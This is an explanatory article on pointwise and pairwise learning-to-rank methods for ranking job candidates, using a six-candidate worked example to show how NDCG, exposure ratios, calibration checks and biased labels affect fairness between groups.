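# Pointwise, pairwise and listwise learning to rank, and fairness between groups in candidate ranking

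## How a trained model ranks candidates, and how the ranking is judged

Learning to rank is a family of machine-learning methods that train a model to put items in order. It developed in web search, where the items are pages and the order depends on a query. Job boards, recruitment agencies and employers now also use it for hiring. The vacancy serves as the query, and the model ranks applicants or people whose CVs are on file, starting with those it rates as the strongest matches.

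Learning to rank has three branches, pointwise, pairwise and listwise, and the choice among them matters for fairness between groups as well as accuracy. Recruiters read ranked lists from the top and often stop before the end, so a group that the model places lower gets fewer calls. How the developer trained the model partly determines whether anyone notices this gap and where they can close it.

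### From the CV database to the recruiter

Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 vacancies that recruiters handled between April 2023 and July 2025 at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal and recruitment agency. For each vacancy, a recommender compares the text of the job ad with CVs from a database of more than 180,000, computes a matching score for each, and puts the 100 highest-scoring CVs on a slate. A recruiter then takes the job from a queue, works through the slate or skips it, searches the database by hand, and writes to the people who look suitable.

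For each vacancy, recruiters view about 106 CVs on average, click on 24 and contact 23. Of 1.35 million contacts, 15% got a positive reply, 14% a negative reply and 71% no reply. Jobindex does not learn who got the job.

Bigger systems add stages to avoid running a compute-heavy model over millions of profiles while a recruiter waits. *Single-Token Expected-Value Scoring for Cold-Start Candidate Ranking* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes three stages used at the job site Indeed. First, a language model turns the recruiter's requirements into search queries, which retrieve a pool of thousands of candidates. A second model then scores each one. Finally, a language model processes the top candidates together, reorders them and writes short explanations for the recruiter.

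Each stage limits the next. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (Zhao and Wei, 2026), a review built on 40 works about recruitment systems, points out that even a perfect re-ranker cannot recover a qualified person whom the retrieval stage missed. A rare job title or a badly scanned CV can keep someone out of the pool. A fairness audit of the ranked pool also leaves out everyone who never entered it.

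Learning to rank mostly concerns the middle stage. It produces a scoring function that takes a vacancy and a candidate and returns a number. Sorting the candidates by that number gives the ranking.

A person then reads the ranked list and may stop before the end. *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring* (Kaya and Bogers, 2025) reports interviews with 40 recruiters, other agency staff, job seekers and company representatives. One recruiter said that "maybe around CV number 20, I would get distracted". Another employee described starting at the top and stopping after finding 30 qualified people, knowing that page two might hold just as many who would never hear from the agency. So two people with equal qualifications and slightly different scores can have very different chances of being contacted.

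### Where the labels come from

To train a scoring function, a developer needs examples of past candidates, each with a label recording how well they suited the vacancy. The label can be whether the recruiter clicked on the CV, wrote to the candidate, interviewed them or hired them. Events closer to the hire are more informative but rarer. Zhao and Wei describe clicks as frequent but weak signals, and successful hires as sparse and late ones. Companies tend to use events between the two. Jobindex trained its recommender on replies from candidates its recruiters had contacted. *Talent Search and Recommendation Systems at LinkedIn* (Geyik, Guo and colleagues, 2018) explains that LinkedIn's recruiter search learns from recruiters' actions and candidates' responses because offers and acceptances are often unavailable or delayed.

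None of these records measures ability. A positive reply at Jobindex means that a recruiter picked this person and that the person liked the job. A missing record is even less informative. Zhao and Wei note that people who did not apply may never have seen the job, not wanted it, thought their chances poor, or been unsuitable. A developer who codes all of these cases as 0 trains the model to treat them alike.

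*Study of the influence of a biased database* (2025) describes two ways recruiters' past choices can bias a model's training data. If earlier recruiters treated stereotypically masculine traits such as assertiveness as signs of a good candidate, the examples labelled "good" reflect that stereotype, and the model is likely to reproduce it. If few women appear among the examples, the model's predictions will put women at a disadvantage even when every label is accurate.

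The second route can do a lot of damage, as *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) illustrates. It studies 88,666 applications to a Fortune 500 company for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. Recruiters there reject 95% of applicants on the CV alone, and about nine in ten interviews end without a hire. The firm therefore observes an interview outcome for roughly one applicant in twenty, and a hire for about one in two hundred. Outcomes exist only for people whom a recruiter already chose, which economists call the selective labels problem.

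Li and colleagues trained an ordinary supervised model on these records and worked out whom it would have interviewed. Black and Hispanic applicants made up 13% of applications, but their share of interviewees fell from 9.4% under the human recruiters to 4.2% under the model. A second model, trained on the same records, scored each applicant at the optimistic end of the range of plausible outcomes, which raised the scores of people unlike those the firm had interviewed before. The share rose to 24.3%. The researchers estimated that the firm would have hired 32% of the first model's picks and 27% of the second's, against 10% of the recruiters' picks. These hiring rates are less certain than the interview shares, because outcomes for applicants whom nobody interviewed had to be inferred from those of similar applicants. Much of the large gap between the two models' interview shares comes from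 how each scored applicants when there was little evidence to go on.

Labels collected after hiring can also be biased. *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues, 2024) describes a loop in which decisions at each stage of hiring, and later in the job, supply the data for the next round. For example, tenure is a common prediction target. Workers who face harassment or discrimination may leave sooner, and a model that favours long tenure can then rank later applicants from the same group lower.

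A newer way to deal with the shortage is to have a language model generate the labels, as Indeed does. For each pair of job and candidate, the model grades how well the person meets the employer's requirements and how well the job suits the person, and a fixed rule combines the two into a single grade from 1 to 5. The grade is 5 when each side is the best fit for the other and 1 when either side is a bad match. Where a real outcome exists, it overrides the generated grade.

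This replaces much of the recruiters' history in the labels with the language model's judgement, including any biases it has. It also risks circular evaluation, because a ranker can score well merely by agreeing with the model that labelled its data. Wang and colleagues guard against this with a live experiment, in which the share of suggested candidates whom employers kept rose by 7% relative to the old hand-weighted formula. The experiment tests whether the ranking is useful but not whether it is biased, because it relies on employers' choices, which the generated labels were meant to replace.

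### Scoring a ranking: precision and NDCG

Suppose six people are on the list for one vacancy, three from group A and three from group B. Two people in each group are qualified (label 1) and one is not (label 0). The model has scored them, and sorting by score gives this ranking:

| Rank | Candidate | Score | Label | Exposure, 1/log₂(1 + rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A1 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.000 |
| 2 | A2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.631 |
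| 3 | B1 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.500 |
| 4 | A3 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.431 |
| 5 | B2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.387 |
| 6 | B3 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.356 |

The simplest test of such a list is precision at k, the share of the top k candidates who are qualified:

P@k = (number of candidates with label 1 in the top k) / k

Here P@3 is 1 and P@4 is 0.75, because A3, at rank 4, is not relevant. Precision at k does not depend on the order within the top k or on the candidates ranked below it.

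Normalised discounted cumulative gain, or NDCG, uses the order. Each candidate contributes their label, divided by a discount that grows with rank. The sum is the discounted cumulative gain:

DCG@k = Σ label(i) / log₂(1 + i), over ranks i = 1 to k

The sum depends on how many qualified people there were to find, so one divides it by the DCG of an ideal ranking, which sorts the same candidates by their labels:

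NDCG@k = DCG@k / ideal DCG@k

The qualified people among the six candidates are at ranks 1, 2, 3 and 5, which gives a DCG of 1 + 0.631 + 0.5 + 0.387 = 2.518. An ideal ranking would put them at ranks 1 to 4, for a DCG of 2.562. The NDCG of the whole list is 2.518 / 2.562 = 0.983.

That score is close to perfect, but the lowest possible score for this list is 0.65, with the two unqualified people at ranks 1 and 2. A high NDCG on a short list with many qualified people is therefore weak evidence of a good ranking. Real tasks are harder, and the model that Indeed deployed reaches an NDCG@10 of about 0.73 on jobs it had not seen in training.

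Some definitions of NDCG replace the label with 2^label − 1. This changes nothing when labels are 0 and 1, but with Indeed's five grades a top candidate would count 31 instead of 5. The logarithm is also a convention. *A Theoretical Analysis of NDCG Type Ranking Measures* (2013) notes that the discount distinguishes NDCG from the many measures that weight every position equally. Zehlike, Yang and Stoyanovich (2022), in *Fairness in Ranking*, justify discounting on the grounds that readers' attention falls further down the list, and add that the base of the logarithm is an empirical matter.

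More important for hiring, NDCG contains no term for groups and treats people with the same label as interchangeable. Swapping A3 and B2 puts the four qualified candidates in the top four places, for an NDCG of 1. Any other order of those four also scores 1, whether the As come first, the Bs come first or they alternate.

NDCG is also only as reliable as the labels. *Fairness in Ranking, Part II*, by Zehlike, Yang and Stoyanovich, describes it as measuring how closely a model reproduces the "ground-truth ranking". In hiring, the ground truth is the record of who got clicked on, called or hired.

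### Why developers train on something else

The usual training procedure cannot maximise NDCG directly. It changes the model's parameters in small steps, using the slope of the objective to find which direction improves it, and NDCG has no useful slope.

In the six-candidate example, raising B2's score from 0.50 to 0.59 leaves NDCG unchanged because B2 is still fifth. Raising it to 0.61 moves B2 past A3, and NDCG jumps from 0.983 to 1. NDCG changes only when one candidate passes another. Pobrotyn and Białobrzeski (2021) state in *NeuralNDCG* that because NDCG relies on sorting, its derivatives are either undefined or zero everywhere. At B2's score of 0.50 the derivative is zero, so it gives a training procedure no indication that raising the score would help.

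Developers therefore train on a substitute, a smooth loss function whose improvement should bring NDCG up with it. *NDCG-Consistent Softmax Approximation with Accelerated Convergence* (2025) calls such substitutes surrogate losses. The three branches of learning to rank are three ways of building one:

- A pointwise loss compares each candidate's score with that candidate's own label.
- A pairwise loss takes two candidates for the same vacancy and grows when the one with the worse label has the higher score.
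- A listwise loss takes the scores of everyone on the list at once and grows as they depart from the order that the labels imply.

The terms pointwise, pairwise and listwise describe how a model is trained. After training, all three kinds of model usually score each candidate separately, and the candidates are then sorted by score. Language models that read several candidates together, as in Indeed's last stage, are an exception. The training loss still affects the ranking, because it determines which mistakes the model had to avoid. Zehlike and colleagues stress that one person's outcome in a ranking depends on everyone else's. For example, B2 is fifth only because A3 scored 0.6. Unlike a pointwise loss, pairwise and listwise losses are based on such comparisons between candidates.

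### Two measures of disparity between groups

Two measures cover most of what auditors ask about a ranked list, and they differ in whether order counts.

The impact ratio treats the top k candidates as selected and the rest as rejected. Each group's selection rate is the share of its members who are selected, and the impact ratio is the lowest selection rate divided by the highest. US enforcement guidelines use 0.8 as a rule-of-thumb threshold. The top two of the six candidates both come from A, so at k = 2 the selection rates are 2/3 and 0, and the ratio is 0. The ratio is 0.50 at k = 3, 0.33 at k = 4 and 0.67 at k = 5.

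The ratio moves that much with no change in the model or the ranking, so a single impact ratio is hard to interpret without knowing how many people the recruiter contacted. Some auditors prefer the difference between the selection rates. Fabris and colleagues warn that a difference hides large disparities when both rates are small, as they are in most hiring. For example, selection rates of 1% and 0.1% differ by only 0.9 percentage points, although one group is ten times as likely to be selected.

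The exposure ratio needs no cut-off. It weights each position by the attention a reader is assumed to give it, here the same 1/log₂(1 + rank) that NDCG uses, and averages the weights within each group. The average is (1 + 0.631 + 0.431) / 3 = 0.687 for group A and (0.5 + 0.387 + 0.356) / 3 = 0.414 for group B. The ratio is the worse-placed group's average divided by the better-placed group's, which is 0.60. Group B therefore gets about 60% as much attention per candidate as group A, even though the list has an NDCG of 0.983.

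The 0.8 rule of thumb is the wrong standard for that 0.60, because a single ranking of two groups of three can only have an exposure ratio between 0.55 and 0.90. Even the most lopsided order, with all As above all Bs, reaches 0.55 because the logarithmic discount falls slowly with rank. Within that range, 0.60 is close to the worst case. A ratio of 1 requires more than one ranking, for instance different orders shown to different recruiters, which is why Zehlike and colleagues define exposure as an average over all the rankings a system might produce.

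They also caution that researchers have not agreed on a definition of exposure. Under the logarithmic curve, the person at rank 100 gets 15% of the attention that rank 1 gets, which seems high if a recruiter loses focus around the 20th CV. A steeper curve would show a bigger gap between A and B.

Like NDCG, both ratios depend on ranks, so they stay constant until two candidates swap places and then jump. Building fairness into training therefore requires a smooth substitute for them too.

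### Everyone, or only the qualified

Both ratios so far count every member of a group, whatever their label. They measure one idea of fairness, often called demographic parity, which is that selection should not depend on group membership. The other idea is that equally qualified candidates should be treated equally, which is measured by the same ratios, computed using only candidates with label 1.

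People who work in hiring strongly prefer the second. Most participants in the interviews by Kaya and Bogers treated qualification as a precondition for discussing fairness. Kaya and Bogers summarized the answers as a rule that all qualified candidates for a job should have the same probability of being seen by a recruiter and of getting a call. One participant said that if five of the 25 qualified people in the database are women, it is normal for one of five people contacted to be a woman.

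The objection to conditioning on qualification is that, in practice, qualification means the label. Fabris and colleagues tie the choice to how much one thinks measurement errors and unjust social structures have shaped the differences between groups. Someone who trusts the labels will want to condition on them, but someone who suspects that past recruiters undervalued a group will not want to use those recruiters' records to excuse a gap.

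Demographic parity and conditional demographic parity are easy to confuse in practice. The Jobindex study of 2026 calls its measure conditional demographic parity and defines it as a comparison among qualified candidates. For its monthly figures, however, it treats every CV online that month as qualified, which by the study's own definition makes the measure plain demographic parity. On that basis, a woman had 0.64 times a man's chance of appearing on the recommender's slate of 100.

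Kaya and Bogers suggest that the model may have learned recruiters' old habits from the years when they still saw names and photos in the search results. That is plausible, but a ratio below 1 doesn't establish it, because even an unbiased model would produce one if more of the vacancies were in fields where most CVs belong to men.

In the six-candidate example, two of the three candidates in each group are qualified, so the two ideas should give similar results, and they do. The qualified candidates in group A, A1 and A2, have an average exposure of 0.815, and those in group B, B1 and B2, have 0.443. The ratio is 0.54, a little worse than the 0.60 for all candidates.

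Now suppose that past recruiters overlooked B2, so B2's label is 0 when it should be 1. The ranking is the same, and the exposure ratio over everyone stays at 0.60. But NDCG rises from 0.983 to 1, its maximum, because the three people with label 1 now hold the top three places. The exposure ratio among people labelled qualified improves from 0.54 to 0.61. For a shortlist of three, the selection rates among people labelled qualified were 100% for A and 50% for B, and are now 100% for both. An auditor who had only these records and checked those selection rates would pass the shortlist.

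## Pointwise learning: scoring each candidate alone

Pointwise learning treats ranking as ordinary prediction. The developer puts every past pair of vacancy and candidate into one table and trains a model to predict each row's label from that row alone. A ranked list is formed only at the end, when new candidates are sorted by their predictions.

### The losses

Let s be a candidate's score and y the label. The squared-error loss adds up the squared misses:

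L = Σ (s − y)²

A3 has a score of 0.6 and a label of 0, so its squared error is 0.36. B2 has a score of 0.5 and a label of 1, so its squared error is 0.25. The squared errors of all six candidates add up to 0.91.

The usual alternative for yes/no labels is cross-entropy:

L = −Σ [y · log(s) + (1 − y) · log(1 − s)]

The score has to lie between 0 and 1, so the model passes its raw output z through the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Cross-entropy penalises confident mistakes much more heavily than squared error does. For an unqualified candidate, a score of 0.99 gives a cross-entropy loss of 4.6 and a squared error of 0.98, while a score of 0.6 gives 0.92 and 0.36.

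Ramanath, Inan and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Deep and Representation Learning for Talent Search at LinkedIn*, describe a neural network that LinkedIn trained with cross-entropy for its recruiter search. The label was 1 if the candidate had replied positively to a recruiter's message. They found this pointwise method simple and reasonably good, but also trained a pairwise version because a recruiter compares candidates within one search.

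Both losses are lowest, on average, when the score equals the true probability that the label is 1. Suppose 100 candidates look identical to the model and 70 of them are qualified. Scoring them all 0.7 gives an average squared error of 0.21, while scoring them all 0.6 or 0.8 gives 0.22. So a pointwise model with enough data and the right features estimates probabilities, which matters a lot for fairness.

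When labels have several grades, a developer can predict the grade as a number or use the ordinal method that Li, Burges and Wu built for web search in *McRank*. They train one yes/no model per boundary between grades, each estimating the chance that the grade is below that boundary. Suppose an applicant's chances of a grade of at most 1, 2, 3 and 4 are 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. Subtracting neighbouring values gives chances of 0.1, 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.1 for grades 1 to 5. The score is the expected grade, 3.3. Sorting by the most likely grade instead (here 4) would leave many ties, and Li, Burges and Wu warn that the resulting order would be very unstable.

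On three web-search datasets, predicting grade probabilities gave an NDCG@10 0.4 to 1.1 points (out of 100) higher than squared-error regression. The ordinal version improved on this very little. Both versions beat LambdaRank, a pairwise method, by a point or more, but LambdaRank used a small neural network and the others used boosted decision trees, so that comparison doesn't separate the effect of the loss from the effect of the model type.

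### Why sorting by probability works

The argument for pointwise learning comes from the probability ranking principle. If each score is the true probability that the candidate is suitable, sorting by score gives the best possible list.

Cossock and Zhang prove a version of this for DCG in *Statistical Analysis of Bayes Optimal Subset Ranking*. Swapping two candidates changes the expected DCG by the difference between the discounts at their ranks times the difference between their expected labels. If A1 and B1, at ranks 1 and 3, have true chances of 0.9 and 0.7, swapping them changes the expected DCG by (1 − 0.5) × (0.7 − 0.9) = −0.10. Whenever a less likely candidate ranks above a more likely one, swapping them improves the list, so the best list has no such pairs.

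Robertson (1977), in *The Probability Ranking Principle in IR*, showed that the principle holds only under certain assumptions, and that the main difficulty is that it treats each document independently of the rest. Hiring has the same difficulty. Suppose a recruiter searches for a "Java developer", and there is a 60% chance that the job is on servers and a 40% chance that it is on phone apps. Every server specialist then has a 0.6 probability of being suitable and every app specialist 0.4, so ranking by probability fills the first page with server specialists. This maximises the expected number of suitable people on the page, but leaves a 40% chance that nobody on it is suitable, which a mixed page would avoid.

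Real scores are only estimates, so Cossock and Zhang also bound the damage from getting them wrong. Let p be a candidate's true expected label and c the discount at each rank. Then

DCG(best order) − DCG(model's order) ≤ √(2 Σ c²) × √(Σ (s − p)²)

The second factor is the square root of the squared error, which the model can reduce in training. If the error goes to zero, so does the lost DCG.

For six candidates the first factor is 2.05. If every score is off by 0.1, the model's DCG is at most 0.50 below that of the ideal order, which is about 2.56. With the scores in the example, and taking the labels as the truth, the bound allows a loss of 1.96, but the actual loss is 0.04 and even the worst possible order would lose only 0.89. The bound is therefore a reason to trust the method only when the model is very good.

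Pointwise training is also cheap. A search that retrieves 2,000 people produces 2,000 terms in the loss, but up to two million pairs.

### What the loss leaves out

Lowering A3's score from 0.6 to 0.49 cuts the squared error by 0.12 and moves A3 below B2, which makes the ranking perfect. Lowering B3's score from 0.4 to 0.2 also cuts the squared error by 0.12, but the ranking stays the same because B3 was already last. Training to reduce squared error therefore doesn't favor the first change, even though only that change improves the ranking.

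The loss can even favour the worse ranking. If all four qualified candidates score 0.55 and the other two score 0.50, the NDCG rises to 1, but the squared error also rises, from 0.91 to 1.31. Li, Burges and Wu similarly point out that a classifier that always guesses one grade too low is wrong every time but can still produce a perfect order.

Cossock and Zhang show that the model needs accurate estimates for the candidates who belong near the top, but for the rest it only needs to avoid overestimates large enough to move them into the top positions. Their loss therefore gives more weight to the top candidates and adds a penalty for overestimating the others. A variation of this loss helped run Yahoo's search engine. The weights take position into account, but the loss still compares each candidate with a label rather than with other candidates.

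The plain loss also gives every row equal weight, so a vacancy with 1,000 candidates counts for 100 times as much as one with ten. It also treats labels from different recruiters as comparable. If one recruiter contacts half of the people on a slate and another contacts one in fifty, the model has to fit that difference too. Cossock and Zhang fit a separate constant for each list during training and then discard it. This removes the recruiter's generosity from the comparison, but the score is no longer a probability.

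### Checking scores against outcomes by group

Pointwise learning gives an auditor a score that has meaning on its own. *Learning to Rank when Grades Matter* (2023) notes that work on learning to rank has mostly aimed to improve ordering, not to predict the grades accurately. A score from a method built for ordering may only make sense next to other scores on the same list. Anyone with the records can test a pointwise score of 0.7 by checking whether about 70% of the people who get it have label 1. Scores that pass this test are calibrated.

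An auditor can use the test as a fairness check by running it separately for each group. In the six-candidate example, the mean label is 0.67 in both groups, but the mean score is 0.77 in group A and 0.53 in group B. On average, the model therefore overrates group A by 0.10 and underrates group B by 0.13.

The finding also suggests a repair, which is to subtract 0.10 from every A score and add 0.13 to every B score. The order then becomes B1, A1, A2, B2, B3, A3. NDCG rises from 0.983 to 1 and the exposure ratio from 0.60 to 0.82, with group A now placed slightly worse than group B. Correcting miscalibrated scores can therefore make the list both fairer and more accurate.

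Three people per group are too few to prove anything. If two thirds of candidates are qualified, an auditor needs about 50 people in a group before a gap of 0.13 is twice its standard error. A gap of 0.05 requires about 350, so groups with few applicants are the hardest to check.

More data does not correct biased labels. Suppose again that past recruiters overlooked B2. Group B's mean label falls to 0.33, and the same scores seem to overrate B by 0.20, twice as much as they overrate A. An auditor would conclude that the model favours B, and recalibrating would push B further down.

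LinkedIn uses calibration by group as its default definition of fairness wherever a model allocates scarce opportunities, including in recruiter search. In *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn*, Quiñonero-Candela, Jain and colleagues (2023) call this equal treatment, meaning that people with the same score should have the same outcomes, whatever their group. They accept that this can preserve an existing imbalance, such as a shortage of women among the people qualified for a job. LinkedIn treats any attempt to correct such an imbalance as a separate product decision.

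Their case study is "People Also Viewed", a feature that recommends profiles to look at. Women did better than men with the same score, so the model was underrating them, and the gap was 13.3%. Without using gender, adding a large set of general member features reduced the gap only to 13.1%, and the best method reduced it to 10.7%. Including gender as a feature reduced it to 2.8%. Adjusting the scores separately for men and women after training removed it entirely in offline tests.

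In a live experiment, the adjusted model narrowed the gap and raised total activity on recommended profiles by 2%. Women accepted 23% of connection requests, up from 20%, and reported slightly fewer of them, although the engineers had worried that showing more women's profiles would bring women more unwanted contact.

This is good evidence that a calibration gap can be real, persistent and worth fixing. But it comes from a feature that suggests profiles to browse rather than an applicant ranker, and the label was whether people connected, not whether anyone got an interview. Comparable published figures for applicant rankers are hard to find, and the closest ones measure something else. *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity* (2025) reports that a model predicting hiring managers' choices from CVs performed equally well for men and women, with an AUC of 0.68. AUC is the chance that a randomly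 chosen person with a good outcome outscores a randomly chosen person with a bad one. Subtracting 0.2 from every woman's score would leave the AUC among women unchanged, so equal AUCs are compatible with a large calibration gap.

In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani and Bana (2026) studied 4 million real applications, all screened by one vendor's algorithms. They found that 26% of the applications from Black candidates went to positions where the screening had an adverse impact on Black candidates under US guidelines. This result shows whom the algorithms let through, but not whether the scores were wrong.

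One obstacle is that companies often do not know who belongs to which group. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that LinkedIn has race or ethnicity data for only about 6% of its US members. Its engineers use surname and location to estimate each member's probability of belonging to each group, then weight that member's result by those probabilities. A member whose surname and location reveal little counts almost equally towards every group, which pulls the group averages together and makes any gap look smaller than it is. LinkedIn now runs this system on live rankings. In one ranking of members, it found low bias by comparing neighbours on the list. It has designed a pointwise version of the test but has not yet deployed it.

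### Thresholds and constraints

A calibrated score also allows a fixed cut-off. An employer can decide to read every CV that scores above 0.7, and that cut-off means the same for a nursing vacancy as for a welding one, however many people apply. Without calibration, a fixed cut-off means little. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) found that the cut-off matching a language model's own yes/no decisions ranged from 53 to 73 out of 100, depending on the model.

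Once there is a cut-off, the problem is a classification problem, and developers can borrow the tools of fair classification. The simplest is a penalty added to the training loss:

L + λ × (mean score of A − mean score of B)²

A larger λ brings the groups' average scores closer together but reduces accuracy more. Other versions equalise the share of each group's qualified people who score above the cut-off, or the share of its unqualified people who do. These goals conflict with one another and with calibration when groups differ in the proportion of members with good labels, so a developer has to choose.

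A shortlist can be more reliable for one group than for another even when the scores are perfectly calibrated. If the As above the cut-off have scores of 0.9 and 0.8 and the only B above it has 0.75, then on average 85% of the selected As will be suitable, but only 75% of the selected Bs. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) gives a method for selecting candidates so that both groups have the same share of suitable people among those selected, and the same share among those rejected. If the scores are slightly miscalibrated, the difference between the groups in each share is at most twice the largest calibration error. An error of 0.05 could therefore produce a gap of up to ten percentage points, though the gaps in the experiments were considerably smaller.

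### Calibrated overall, unfair within a vacancy

All of these checks pool candidates from many vacancies, but candidates compete only within one. Korevaar, McConnell and colleagues (2023), in *Matched Pair Calibration for Ranking Fairness*, work at Meta and argue that the pooled comparison can therefore mislead. Take everyone with a score of 0.6, and suppose there are equal numbers of candidates in each filled cell of this table:

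| Vacancies | Share of As who are suitable | Share of Bs who are suitable |
|---|---|---|
| Both groups apply | 50% | 70% |
| Only As apply | 70% | – |
| Only Bs apply | – | 50% |
| All vacancies | 60% | 60% |

The score is perfectly calibrated for both groups overall. But whenever an A and a B with the same score compete, the B is much more likely to be suitable and deserves the higher place.

Korevaar and colleagues' test looks only at pairs for the same vacancy in which a member of one group scores just below a member of the other. If the lower-scored group has better outcomes on average, the model is scoring that group too low. In the original six-candidate ranking, two pairs have a B at most 0.1 below an A. In the first, A2 and B1 are both qualified, so the difference is 0. In the second, B2 is qualified and A3 is not, so the difference is 1. The average difference is 0.5 in B's favour,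 so this test agrees with the group means.

### Squeezed scores

A group can also lose exposure when nothing is wrong with the calibration. Keep the labels and change the scores:

| Rank | Candidate | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A1 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 2 | A2 | 0.80 | 1 |
| 3 | B1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 4 | B2 | 0.65 | 1 |
| 5 | B3 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 6 | A3 | 0.30 | 0 |

Both groups now have a mean score of 0.67, equal to their mean label, so the calibration check shows no gap and the penalty on the difference between group means is zero. The matched-pair test shows no gap either, because only one pair, A2 and B1, is close enough to compare, and both candidates are qualified. The squared error has fallen from 0.91 to 0.69, and the NDCG is 1.

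But the top two are both from A, so a recruiter who calls only the top two calls no one from B. The exposure ratio is 0.66, barely better than the original 0.60, and among qualified candidates it is 0.57.

The B scores run only from 0.60 to 0.75, while the A scores run from 0.30 to 0.90. Scores bunch together like this when the model has less information about one group. If it had no information about the individual members of B, the score that minimises the squared error would be the group average, 0.67, for all three, which would place them below A1 and A2 and above A3. As the information improves, the scores spread out towards 0 and 1. So a model with a lot of data on the careers typical of A and little on those typical of B can be right on average about both groups and still rarely score a B candidate high enough to rank first.

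Which group loses depends on how far down the ranking the recruiter goes. With five places, all three Bs get in but only two As do. An auditor who used 0.5 as the pass mark would conclude that the model favours B, because B3 passes without being qualified. But most hiring takes a small share from the top, and this puts the group with squeezed scores at a disadvantage.

The probability ranking principle supports this order, because if the scores are true probabilities, any other order has a lower expected DCG. An employer could defend the list on those grounds, but the uncertainty about B may come from the employer's own past choices of whom to interview.

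Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues describe a related problem, in which a calibrated model keeps showing few members of a group because the group may be harder to learn about or the data may hold too few examples of it. They propose reserving a small share of sessions, 5% in their illustration, for showing people who might be qualified but on whom there is little data. They also mention ranking by the upper end of a confidence interval instead of the best estimate, which raises candidates the model is unsure about. This is close to the optimistic scoring that Li, Raymond and Bergman tried on the Fortune 500 firm's applicants.

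A more direct fix is to stretch the B scores until they are as spread out as the A scores. In the example, this puts B1 first with a score of 1.02, which cannot be a probability. A smaller stretch would avoid an impossible score but would still give B1 a higher one than the evidence supports. A developer who wants more exposure for group B without gathering better information about it has to either use miscalibrated scores or depart from the order the calibrated scores give.

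## Pairwise learning: training on comparisons

In pairwise learning, the developer trains the model to give the higher score to whichever of two candidates for the same vacancy has the better label, instead of estimating how likely each candidate is to have label 1. This is closer to the ranking task, but an auditor loses the calibrated score on which most of the pointwise checks relied.

### Forming the pairs

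For each vacancy, the developer pairs every candidate with every other candidate whose label differs. The developer never pairs candidates from different vacancies, because they did not compete for the same job.

The six-candidate example has 15 possible pairs. In seven of them, both people have the same label, so those pairs are left out. Each of the other eight pairs one of the four qualified people with A3 or B3. The ranking puts seven of these eight in the right order, and its one mistake is placing A3 above B2.

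The share of correctly ordered pairs is therefore 7/8, or 0.875. Burges, Ragno and Le point out in *Learning to Rank with Nonsmooth Cost Functions* that, with labels of 0 and 1, this share equals the AUC, computed here within one vacancy. Pairs with equal labels are not counted, so a model that always ranked qualified As above equally qualified Bs could still have a perfect AUC.

Training pairs can come from direct preferences instead of labels. Burges (2010), in *From RankNet to LambdaRank to LambdaMART*, notes that this works even when the preferences are inconsistent, for example when a judge prefers the first item to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first. A recruiter who picks one of two CVs supplies a usable pair without grading either.

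A wrong label does more damage in pairwise training than in pointwise training. If past recruiters overlooked B2, the pointwise table has one wrong row out of six. The pairwise data gains three false comparisons, which rank B2 below A1, A2 and B1, and loses two true ones, which ranked B2 above A3 and B3. A model that orders all nine resulting pairs as labelled has an AUC of 1, even though three of those pairs are wrong.

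Vacancies with many candidates also dominate a pairwise loss more than a pointwise one. If recruiters contact half of the candidates, a vacancy with 1,000 people produces 250,000 pairs and one with ten people produces 25, a ratio of 10,000 to 1, compared with 100 to 1 for a pointwise loss. A survey of learning to rank by Liu (2009) describes the usual remedy, dividing each query's loss by its number of pairs, and reports that this significantly improved search results. Without it, a hiring model learns mostly from jobs with many applicants, and a group that applies mainly for jobs with few applicants has little influence on the scores.

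### RankNet and Ranking SVM

Let d be the score of the better-labelled candidate minus the score of the other. RankNet, which Liu calls probably the first learning-to-rank algorithm in a commercial search engine, turns d into a probability that the better-labelled candidate belongs higher:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

Its loss for the pair is the negative logarithm of that probability:

L = log(1 + e^(−d))

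Ranking SVM uses the hinge loss, which falls in a straight line and reaches zero once the better candidate leads by 1:

L = max(0, 1 − d)

Three of the eight pairs show how the losses behave:

| Pair, better label first | d | RankNet loss | Ranking SVM loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| B2 and A3 | −0.1 | 0.74 | 1.1 |
| B1 and A3 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.9 |
| A1 and B3 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.5 |

Over all eight pairs, the RankNet loss is 4.73 and the Ranking SVM loss is 6.2. Pairs already in the right order account for most of both totals. Under RankNet, even a tied pair has a loss of 0.69, so training keeps pushing the two candidates' scores apart.

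Both losses are smooth or nearly smooth substitutes for the number of wrongly ordered pairs, so reducing them should raise the AUC. It may not, because a model can also reduce either loss by widening the score gap in pairs it already orders correctly.

Liu also reports the criticism that RankNet's loss has no upper limit, so a few difficult pairs can dominate training. In hiring, these pairs are likely to include mislabelled ones, such as pairs with a strong candidate whom earlier recruiters passed over.

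### Why 0.7 can mean different things

Adding a constant c to every score for a vacancy changes nothing in a pairwise loss, because the constant cancels:

(s₁ + c) − (s₂ + c) = s₁ − s₂

If the model had scored all six candidates 0.2 higher, the ranking, the AUC and both pairwise losses would be the same, but the squared error would rise from 0.91 to 1.11. Pairwise training does not fix the overall level of the scores, so a score of 0.7 can be strong for a nursing vacancy and weak for a welding vacancy.

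This undermines the calibration check. Group B's mean score was originally 0.13 below its mean label, so B's scores seemed too low. With 0.2 added, the mean score is 0.07 above the mean label, so they seem too high. An employer who reads every CV above a fixed cut-off has the same problem, because the number of people who pass depends on a constant that training doesn't determine.

Adding a constant to every score in a vacancy does not change comparisons within that vacancy. Group A's mean score is still 0.23 above group B's, and the impact ratio at a given k and the exposure ratio depend only on the candidates' order. An auditor of a pairwise model should therefore compute the gap within each vacancy and average the gaps, rather than pool the raw scores.

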